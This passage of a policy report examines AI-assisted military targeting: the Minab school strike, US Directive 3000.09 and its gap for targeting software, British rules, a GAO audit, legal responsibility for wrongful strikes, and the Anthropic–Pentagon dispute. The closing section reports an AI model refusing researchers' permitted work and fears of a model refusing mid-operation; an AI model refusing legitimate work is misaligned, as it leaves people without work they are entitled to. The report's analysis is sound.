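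Other investigators have focused on what the military should have done. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made a similar criticism in March, and noted that nobody had produced evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. Neither conclusion depends on whether AI was involved, because a force has to verify its targets however it finds them.

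### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses told members that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists both decision-support systems and autonomous weapons among its subjects. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, and none represented the Pentagon or Palantir.

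The critics' argument applies even if software never fires a weapon. When software produces targets faster than people can verify them, a commander has to trust the description he receives or delay the attack. If his superiors won't accept a delay, his approval adds little protection. The first day of the Iran war makes this concern more than theoretical, though the evidence from Minab suggests that political pressure for a large attack, and not only the software, contributed to the haste.

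A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had prioritised adopting AI over governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). They were asking for an investigation, so their letter is not itself evidence that AI caused any particular mistake.

The fullest defence of the targeting process came from outside the hearing. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel who works with AI, had argued in June in *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) that people remained central to targeting. In the article, which gives his personal views, he wrote that software sorts and ranks information, but analysts verify it, lawyers review it and commanders make the final decision. He also pointed out that targets can escape when targeting is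 slow. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews could fire their Scud missiles and drive away before American forces could strike the launchers.

Fecteau thought flawed intelligence was a more likely cause of the Minab strike than AI. An earlier strike gives some support to that view. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners located their intended target wrongly and the databases they checked did not show where the embassy was. A force can therefore bomb the wrong building because of bad records, even without AI. But faster targeting lets a force act on more bad records before anyone corrects them.

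Fecteau also wrote that people had validated the Minab strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. That is hard to reconcile with officials' later account that images had shown the changes for almost a decade. Either reviewers studied recent images and missed a fence, a separate entrance and a playground, or they didn't study them and the verification Fecteau relies on did not happen. In both cases, the human review in the procedure did not protect the children.

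The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Fecteau himself warned that AI recommendations can lead people to confirm the model's logic without challenging it, and the critics can accept that a commander approved each strike. The two sides disagree about whether the present reviews are good enough. The Pentagon could help answer that question by measuring how long reviewers spend on each target and how many targets they reject, but Stanley gave Congress neither figure.

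## What must a system pass before it is fielded?

An American weapon that picks its own targets normally has to pass realistic tests, a legal review and two reviews by senior Pentagon officials before troops can use it. A program that only recommends targets can be fielded without the weapons reviews, even if a commander follows every recommendation. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives proposed rules for such programs. President Trump ordered a new version of the weapons directive by early September, but none appears to be public. Britain applies one AI directive to both kinds of system.

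Suppose a company offers a brigade two products that contain the same vehicle detector. One is a drone that flies over an area its operator has marked, finds rocket launchers and dives at them on its own. The other is a targeting program that reports a launcher in an orchard, recommends an artillery battery to fire on it and waits for the commander's order. In either product, the detector would mistake a farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes for a launcher.

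### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, contains the American rules for the hunting drone. Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target. If an operator picks out one launcher or a particular formation of tanks on her screen and sends the drone to destroy it, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if the drone steers itself all the way. A model of tank or launcher is too general to count as a selected target, so if she sends the drone to destroy any launcher of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, even though she chose the model, drew the boundary and can call the drone back.

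Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a flexible standard that the United States also defends at the UN. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. The drone must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more instructions. The operator's controls must make clear what she has to do and what the drone will do, show the drone's status, and give her a clear way to switch functions on and off.

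Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes a stricter view in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). He thinks people can exercise that judgment only if they understand a system's operating boundaries through development, testing and training. By that standard, an operator who had never heard that the detector was trained on desert images could not judge properly at dusk in an orchard, whatever controls she had.

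Designers must also use technology and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Staff must therefore be able to explain the technology, but the drone need not explain each choice. An engineer might satisfy the requirement by describing how the company trained the detector, even if they could not tell an investigator why the lorry scored 82 per cent.

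### Two rounds of senior review

The hunting drone needs approval before formal development and again before it is fielded, or put into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

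| Subject | What they verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that commanders and operators can exercise it |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using it account for the risk to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone will watch for changes in surroundings, data and use |
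| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers have shown they can reprogram the system quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training, doctrine and understandable controls are ready |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the system will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

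These reviews give officials several chances to catch the problem with the lorry. Before development, they could ask which farm vehicles the company plans to test, and before fielding, they could ask what the tests found. The drone also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A drone approved for open desert might therefore need another approval for farmland, depending on whether officials consider the change substantial.

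The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so nobody has to prove that the drone never makes a mistake. The directive gives no number for an acceptable level. If the drone attacked one wrong vehicle in every 200, the reviewers could accept that rate in an empty desert and reject it near a village.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised autonomous systems that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed uncrewed ones, if they target only equipment. A Phalanx gun defending a crewed ship against missiles is one example. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. The hunting drone is not exempt, because it searches for targets. All exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on testing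 and design.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The separate rules on testing and legal review still apply, but officials outside the service that wants the weapon no longer have to agree to it. The waiver is most likely to come up in a war, when a service is under the most pressure to accept risks.

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He added that it does not cover science and technology work. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Supporters of a ban will agree, since the directive is a procedure for approving such weapons. The procedure is valuable because it requires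 named senior officials to consider a weapon before its makers have spent most of the money. Its main weakness is that these officials all work for the department that wants the weapon.

### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so a single review just before fielding would come late.

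Lawyers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at military targets. The answers for a rifle are much the same everywhere, but the last answer for the hunting drone depends on how well its detector tells launchers from lorries in the surroundings where it is used. The lawyers therefore need the engineers' test results, and may have to approve the drone only for the conditions tested. If the company later retrains the detector, their conclusions may no longer hold.

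Each state reviews its own weapons. It does not have to publish the results, and no international body checks them. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from the senior review.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has shortened some of these reviews for weapons that defend against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises the memorandum he signed on 28 September 2026. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work.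 *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued the memorandum in November.

Banning duplicate reviews makes sense when two services want the same gun for the same job. It is riskier with machine-learning software, which may perform differently in new surroundings even if the weapon itself hasn't changed. A detector that separates drones from birds at a desert base could do worse at a harbour with many gulls, but an official who wanted to test it again would first have to show that the move was a material change.

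### Where the targeting program escapes

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The targeting program applies no force itself, so its makers need neither senior review and do not have to meet the directive's rules on realistic testing, understandable controls or explainable technology. Investigators examined the role of one such program, the Maven Smart System, in the Minab school strike.

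The rules depend on where the software runs. If a manufacturer builds the detector into a missile launcher to point out possible targets to the crew, the directive treats the combination as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the brigade runs the same detector on a computer at headquarters and an officer passes the result to the battery, the detector is probably outside the directive, even though the farmer in the lorry is in the same danger.

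A change of settings could bring the targeting program back under the directive. If the brigade connected it to automated guns that fire after a 60-second countdown unless the intelligence officer cancels, the program and guns could select and attack a target without further human action. The directive counts that as an autonomous weapon even though a person can override it, and because the system is not defending anything, it would need both senior reviews. If soldiers at the battery still loaded and fired on the software's instructions, the brigade could argue, but only weakly, that people were still intervening, because those soldiers could not check the target.

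If the brigade replaced the countdown with an "approve" button, the system would not need senior review. This would be true even if the officer had only nine seconds for each decision, because the directive sets no minimum time for a person to think.

| Check | Hunting drone | Targeting program |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09's rules on design, testing and training | Yes | No |
| Senior review before development and before fielding | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it | No |
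| Legal review as a new weapon | Yes | Probably not in the United States; arguable under Article 36 |
| The AI principles of 2020 | Yes, and the senior reviewers check them | Yes, but without a senior weapons review |
| General rules on software | Yes | Yes |

Article 36 arguably applies to targeting software because the article covers methods of warfare as well as weapons. A brigade that lets software pick most of its targets has changed how it fights, and a lawyer could reasonably call that a new method. But a state that prefers a narrow reading can treat the software as office equipment that needs no Article 36 review.

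The targeting program still faces some checks. Its users must obey the law of war, and the presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to test their AI. The Pentagon's new software instruction also requires developers to examine AI-written code for security vulnerabilities, safety implications and subtle bugs, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These code checks are useful, but a detector with flawless code could still mistake pipes for launch tubes.

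### The House proposal and the overdue revision

The House Armed Services Committee tried to close this gap in its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The wording covers planning, developing targets, choosing weapons for them and recommending attacks, so it would include the targeting program, and probably the river-crossing assistant if one of its plans involved an attack.

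Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said the measure would be a "big change". He argued that ordinary planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different kinds of expertise, whereas AI may consider the same factors but people can hardly tell how it reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force chief information officer, agreed that such systems need congressional oversight, but worried that officials would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved.

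*Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, instead proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. Existing reviews would then apply automatically, whereas the House proposal leaves the Pentagon to decide what the new guidelines require. But the wider definition could be hard to limit. A program that predicts the weather for an air strike also contributes to the attack, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials can't review every such program. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them entirely.

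The Pentagon could combine the best parts of the two proposals by applying the directive's rules on testing, controls and training to all software that recommends attacks, and requiring the senior review only for software that a unit connects directly to weapons. The targeting program's makers would then have to test it on farm vehicles at dusk, but would not have to wait for three officials to review it.

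The House proposal does not appear to have become law. It was in the committee's version of the bill in June, but the House and Senate would both have to accept it in the final text.

The Pentagon could have made the change itself when it revised the directive. Trump's memorandum of 5 June ordered a revision within 90 days, by 3 September, and then a review every year. Segye Ilbo reported on 27 September that the new version was not yet public, and none appears to have come out since. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it, as it did with the joint targeting doctrine, although it released the 2012 and 2023 versions. Until a new text appears, outsiders cannot know whether it covers targeting programs, still requires explainable technology, or keeps the five principles from 2020, which the 2023 version repeats and makes binding on AI in weapons.

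### Britain's directive for all military AI

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They cover AI throughout defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon, so they apply to both the hunting drone and the targeting program.

The publication turns the five British principles into duties for particular people. Each main part of the ministry has to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how it applies the principles. Project teams have to assess a system's ethical risks, along with its safety, security and legality, from planning through development, testing and use. The greater the risk, the more senior the person who has to accept it.

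Before fielding the targeting program, the team would have to consider what could happen if the detector was used on vehicles unlike those in its training images. Someone with enough authority would have to accept the remaining risk, and the team would have to reassess the risk when the brigade moved from desert to farmland. The hunting drone would need all this and an Article 36 review, and would also have to satisfy the British policy on human involvement in weapons.

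This avoids the American problem of the same detector being subject to different rules in two products. But the organisation that wants a system also helps to rate its risk, and a team in a hurry has a reason to rate it low enough for a less senior officer to approve the system. The ministry could check for this by comparing the original ratings with the mistakes each system later made.

### The audit of ten American projects

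For American military software outside the weapons directive, the main AI-specific guidance is six responsible-AI tenets from 2021. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how the Pentagon applies them. For the report, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself.

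The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which gives most of the counts.

| Question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks of using the system in operations? | Six had, four had not |
| Did the system's requirements match the tenets? | Four said they did not |
| Would someone continuously monitor its outputs after fielding? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
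| Had the organisation established an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | Nine had |
| Had it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | Seven had |

The six teams that identified risks had at least looked for them, so their findings are not necessarily a bad sign. The four that found none may have safe systems or may not have looked hard enough.

The answers about requirements are more worrying, though the accounts differ slightly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports that in four cases the requirements were not "aligned" with the tenets. EconoTimes reports that no requirements matched them. On either account, a supplier could deliver what the Pentagon had ordered and still ignore the tenets.

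The three officials did not know about monitoring. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 closes that gap by requiring senior reviewers to verify that a monitoring arrangement exists before the weapon enters service. A target-recognition program at headquarters may have only the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that these come from a memo, not a department instruction. If nobody monitored the brigade's detector, its errors at dusk could continue for months.

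A survey of ten can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher, so GAO covered less than 3 per cent of them. Even if the ten had been a random sample, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share of about 7 to 65 per cent. GAO cautioned that the results do not represent the whole department. They also rely on officials' reports on their own projects, some of which were at an early stage.

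The survey ended five months before Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, so the answers cannot show whether that strategy weakened oversight. The survey also took place around the end of a gap in meetings of the Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department share solutions. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four organisations told GAO that they had run into problems in that period that collaboration might have eased.

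Other answers described obstacles that a project team could not remove alone. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the report at length, mentions a Marine Corps complaint that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force reported that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, so a team could be unable to get the information it needed to follow the principle of traceability.

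The office meant to help such teams is very small. The Pentagon authorised ten positions for its Responsible AI Division in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. In August 2025 the department moved the whole AI office down a level, so its chief reports to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary. As of April 2026, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

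Directive 3000.09 makes the same plan binding on weapons, including the hunting drone, and instructs the AI office to help turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". Without such requirements, the senior reviewers have to decide for themselves what evidence would show that a drone is traceable or governable.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter that defines its responsibilities and meeting schedule, and address the division's staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October. The Pentagon did not reply when NPR asked when it would. Its response to an earlier recommendation, to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce, gives some reason to doubt that it will follow through. The Pentagon partly agreed to that recommendation, and in August 2024 it promised to label the relevant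 jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money. A year later, it had sent GAO no further information.

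## Who answers for a wrongful attack?

A state answers under international law for a wrongful attack by its forces, whether or not software contributed to the mistake. Convicting a person is much harder, because the main war crimes require intent, and an honest belief that a building was a military target usually rules intent out. Some philosophers argue that learning machines can leave nobody to blame, while other critics fear that all the blame will fall on the person nearest the controls. Software suppliers rarely answer for attacks. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court after a dispute over whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its product.

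Suppose a brigade's targeting software reports that vans gather behind a long building at four every morning, and that the building has a generator and an aerial. It labels the building a supply depot, with a score of 94 per cent. The analyst has seen the software get everything right all week, so she accepts the label without opening a street map, which would have shown that the building is a bakery. The commander asks whether she has confirmed the target, and she says yes. He approves the strike, which kills eleven people on the night shift.

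### The state

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations, according to articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Attribution is easy here because the analyst and the commander belong to the armed forces. Their conduct counts as the state's, regardless of how the software produced its label or which company wrote it.

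The breach is harder to show. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. An honest mistake doesn't automatically break that rule. If the only map had been ten years old and no drone had been available, the state might have done all it could. But the analyst could have opened a current map in seconds, so the state probably broke the rule even if neither she nor the commander committed a crime.

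The state then owes full reparation, but victims often have no court where they can claim it. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts usually give foreign states immunity.

In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. The settlement did not determine who on the ship should have acted differently.

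### The analyst and the commander

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally attack civilians or civilian buildings. A mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent. A commander's liability therefore depends more on what the commander believed than on how badly the software performed.

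| What the commander believed | Is it an intentional attack on civilians? | What else could happen to him |
|---|---|---|
| He knew it was a bakery | Yes | Prosecution under his own country's law |
| He thought it might well be a bakery and didn't care | Disputed | Prosecution, if the law that applies treats recklessness as enough |
| He had no doubts, but a careful officer would have checked | No | Discipline, or a charge such as dereliction of duty |
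| He still had no doubts after every feasible check | No | Probably nothing |

Courts have disagreed about the second row. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally interpreted their statute more strictly.

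The commander and the analyst in the bakery case both belong in the third row. The 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, illustrates how such cases tend to end. American investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict but that nobody had known the building was a hospital, and concluded that the attack was not a war crime. The military disciplined 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges.

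Software can make such a defence easier. A score of 94 per cent from a system that has been right all week is good evidence that the analyst was sincere. The software's records could also count against her if they show that she dismissed a warning.

Command responsibility is a separate form of liability, for superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The commander approved the strike himself, so a prosecutor would look first at his own conduct. Command responsibility better fits his general, who might, for example, have received three reports from officers that the software had mislabelled civilian buildings and done nothing.

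The Rome Statute covers a military commander who "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about the crimes. Additional Protocol I covers superiors who knew, or who had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a breach was happening or about to happen. The protocol's wording is narrower. It might cover a general who left the three reports unread, but not one who never asked for reports, whereas the Rome Statute might cover both.

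Both tests concern what subordinates do, so they don't cover a wrong label produced by software, which is neither a subordinate's act nor a crime. If the analyst and the commander made honest mistakes, neither committed a war crime that the general could have prevented. A general could therefore know that the software often mislabels buildings and still escape this form of liability. Military discipline can fill part of the gap. American military law, for example, allows a charge of dereliction of duty for negligence. In the doctrine that commanders remain responsible, "responsible" has a broader meaning than it would in a war crimes court.

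### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that some machines leave nobody who can fairly take the blame. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are justly responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns in use can change the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
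3. Neither of them is therefore justly responsible for what it does as a result of that learning.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give such machines up, so he expected society to have to deal with the gap. Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone be justly responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The designers are not responsible if an autonomous weapon makes choices that they could not predict and had warned about.
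3. The commander is not responsible, because his orders do not determine which target the weapon chooses.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Neither argument fits the bakery strike exactly. Engineers often fix a detector's weights before fielding it, so the software may not learn in use, although nobody can foresee each of its mistakes. Sparrow wrote about weapons that choose their own targets, while here a commander chose to fire. He controlled the strike but did not know enough about the building, and he could have asked for more information.

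Critics of the gap deny different premises.

| Reply | Premise it denies | At the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders can be responsible | That a person must be able to predict a machine's particular choice to answer for it | He relied on software that he knew could be wrong |
| Designers can be responsible | That they cannot foresee enough | They could foresee that some labels with high scores would be wrong |
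| States can be responsible | That the responsible party must be an individual who controlled the machine | The state compensates the families |
| Some deaths can be nobody's fault | That a just war needs a responsible person for every death | The mistake falls within an error rate that was fair to the people at risk |

Johannes Himmelreich and Marcus Schulzke have each argued that commanders can be responsible for wrongful attacks by autonomous weapons. Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility is shared along the chain of command, including by the people who set the conditions for using a weapon. The case for holding a commander responsible is convincing if he knew the weapon was unreliable, even if he couldn't predict whom it would attack. It is much weaker if the weapon's developer had hidden the problem from him.

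The same reasoning applies to designers. If a score of 94 per cent is well calibrated, about six in every hundred labels with that score are wrong, and an engineer can predict this without knowing which six. But she may have told the force to expect these errors, in which case the force chose to use the software despite them.

Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should compensate the victims of serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual is at fault. Sparrow could reply that the families want to know who did wrong and would not learn this from a payment. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller deny Sparrow's first premise in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They compare weapons to engineered products such as bridges, which can be acceptably safe without being perfect, and want the public to regulate how reliable weapons must be.

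Together, the replies show that someone can nearly always be held responsible for a strike like the one on the bakery, but they do not ensure that it will be the right person.

### The moral crumple zone

The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system and the organisations behind it.

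One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes more than the panel that had misled them.

The analyst is an obvious candidate for the crumple zone because she accepted the label and the log has her name beside it. But her share of the blame depends on what she could have done. Much of it is fairly hers if she had ten minutes and a map open on the next screen, but if she had only nine seconds and no map, the inquiry should also examine the people who gave her that job.

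Doctrine that always names a responsible commander shifts blame from the analyst to the commander, which is usually an improvement. It also keeps officers from each assuming that another has checked the target. A commander who expects to answer for an attack also has a reason to ask for test results and more staff.

Whether this works depends on what he can do with the answers. In one brigade, the commander has seen the tests, can put off any target until tomorrow and can switch the software off. In another, a higher headquarters chose the software, cut the review staff and demanded 200 targets by dawn. The British Army calls commanders "wholly accountable", so both men answer equally for the bakery. In the first brigade, the rule blames someone who had control. In the second, it makes the commander a moral crumple zone in place of someone more junior, and the word "wholly" makes this worse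 because it leaves the headquarters with nothing to answer for.

A better rule would also name whoever chose the software, set the pace and decided how many people would review the targets. At Minab, the defense secretary made the cuts to the civilian harm team, and no commander in the region could have answered for them alone. Senior officers are sometimes blamed too. The 16 people disciplined over the Kunduz hospital attack included a general and members of the aircrew.

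### What a reasonable commander must know

Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time. A tribunal at Nuremberg applied this standard in 1948 to the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. The judges thought he might have been wrong, but acquitted him of that charge because the danger had looked real to him.

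AI makes it hard to decide what information a reasonable commander would insist on having. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, argues that Australia's published doctrine has not settled this. The Australian defence department's AI policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, adherence to principles and proportionate controls, but sets no standard for an officer who has to act on an AI recommendation. The targeting doctrine that might contain such a standard was still under review.

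In The Cove article's example, a commander receives a recommendation at 2.47 a.m. from a model that an ally supplied. It concerns one of seven targets on a list and has a confidence score of 0.94. He has 90 seconds to decide, and his legal officer has 30 seconds to advise him. The commander has never met the allied analysts who watched the target for sixteen hours. He asks whether he is working to the ally's standard or Australia's. According to the article, in practice Australians work to whatever standard the ally built into its tool, but still answer to Australian law.

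Even if all seven targets had a well-calibrated score of 0.94 and the errors were independent, there would be about a 35 per cent chance that at least one target was wrong (1 − 0.94^7).

The article offers five draft procedures for units to try:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one.
- A flag marks targets whose data are doubtful or whose model has recently changed.
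- A second person must authorise strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer asks five set questions.
- The unit reviews each AI-recommended strike afterwards and records which model it used.

One of the legal officer's questions, whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", would probably have saved the bakers, because nobody had any such evidence. The other procedures offer weaker protection. People could come to read out the four facts without thinking about them, and the flag would only change the paperwork and trigger a review, not stop a strike. Asking five questions in 30 seconds also leaves only six seconds for each.

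A reasonable commander should therefore know at least what evidence supports the label apart from the software, how old that evidence is, whether anyone has tested the software in similar conditions, and what nobody has checked. He does not need to understand how the detector's layers work, just as he does not need to know how to build a radar. He also has to know whether the deadline is real. A rocket launcher may drive off in 90 seconds, but a bakery will still be there tomorrow, so a careful officer would have waited. The article ends with "You can say no," and it is fair to hold a commander responsible for an approval only if he really could have refused.

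### The supplier

Suppliers are well protected in American courts. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the government and the makers of the Aegis system, but a federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A software company is therefore unlikely to be held liable to victims' families, but the warning requirement gives it a reason to disclose its product's weaknesses.

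A supplier can also try to prevent harm through its contract, as Anthropic did by banning the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

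In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told its representatives that he found their concerns "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree and said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and by early March he had designated it under two laws.

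Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the law at issue | An adversary | Any person |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the judges | To retaliate for public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
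| Result | Against the Pentagon | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case in Washington depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its reasons did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the word covered only subversive or deceptive manipulation, and warned that the government could now punish any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

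The Washington ruling leaves the Pentagon free to exclude Anthropic, despite the company's victory in California. In September the department expected to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had overturned similar rulings before. The court had not yet decided when he wrote on 20 November.

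### Who should set the limits?

The first argument for the chain of command is that commanders answer to courts martial and elected leaders, while a company answers mainly to its owners and customers. A company also cannot see the intelligence behind an operation. And a force that buys from eight suppliers could end up with eight sets of rules and have to work out during a battle which applied.

The Pentagon particularly feared that a model might refuse to work during an operation and lead to deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority found this fear reasonable. The judges cited Claude's refusal to help some researchers at a federal agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The California court described the refusals more mildly, saying that the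 agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said publicly that the company had never objected to particular operations. If Anthropic did threaten to block one, the Pentagon had more reason to worry about a veto than his statement suggests.

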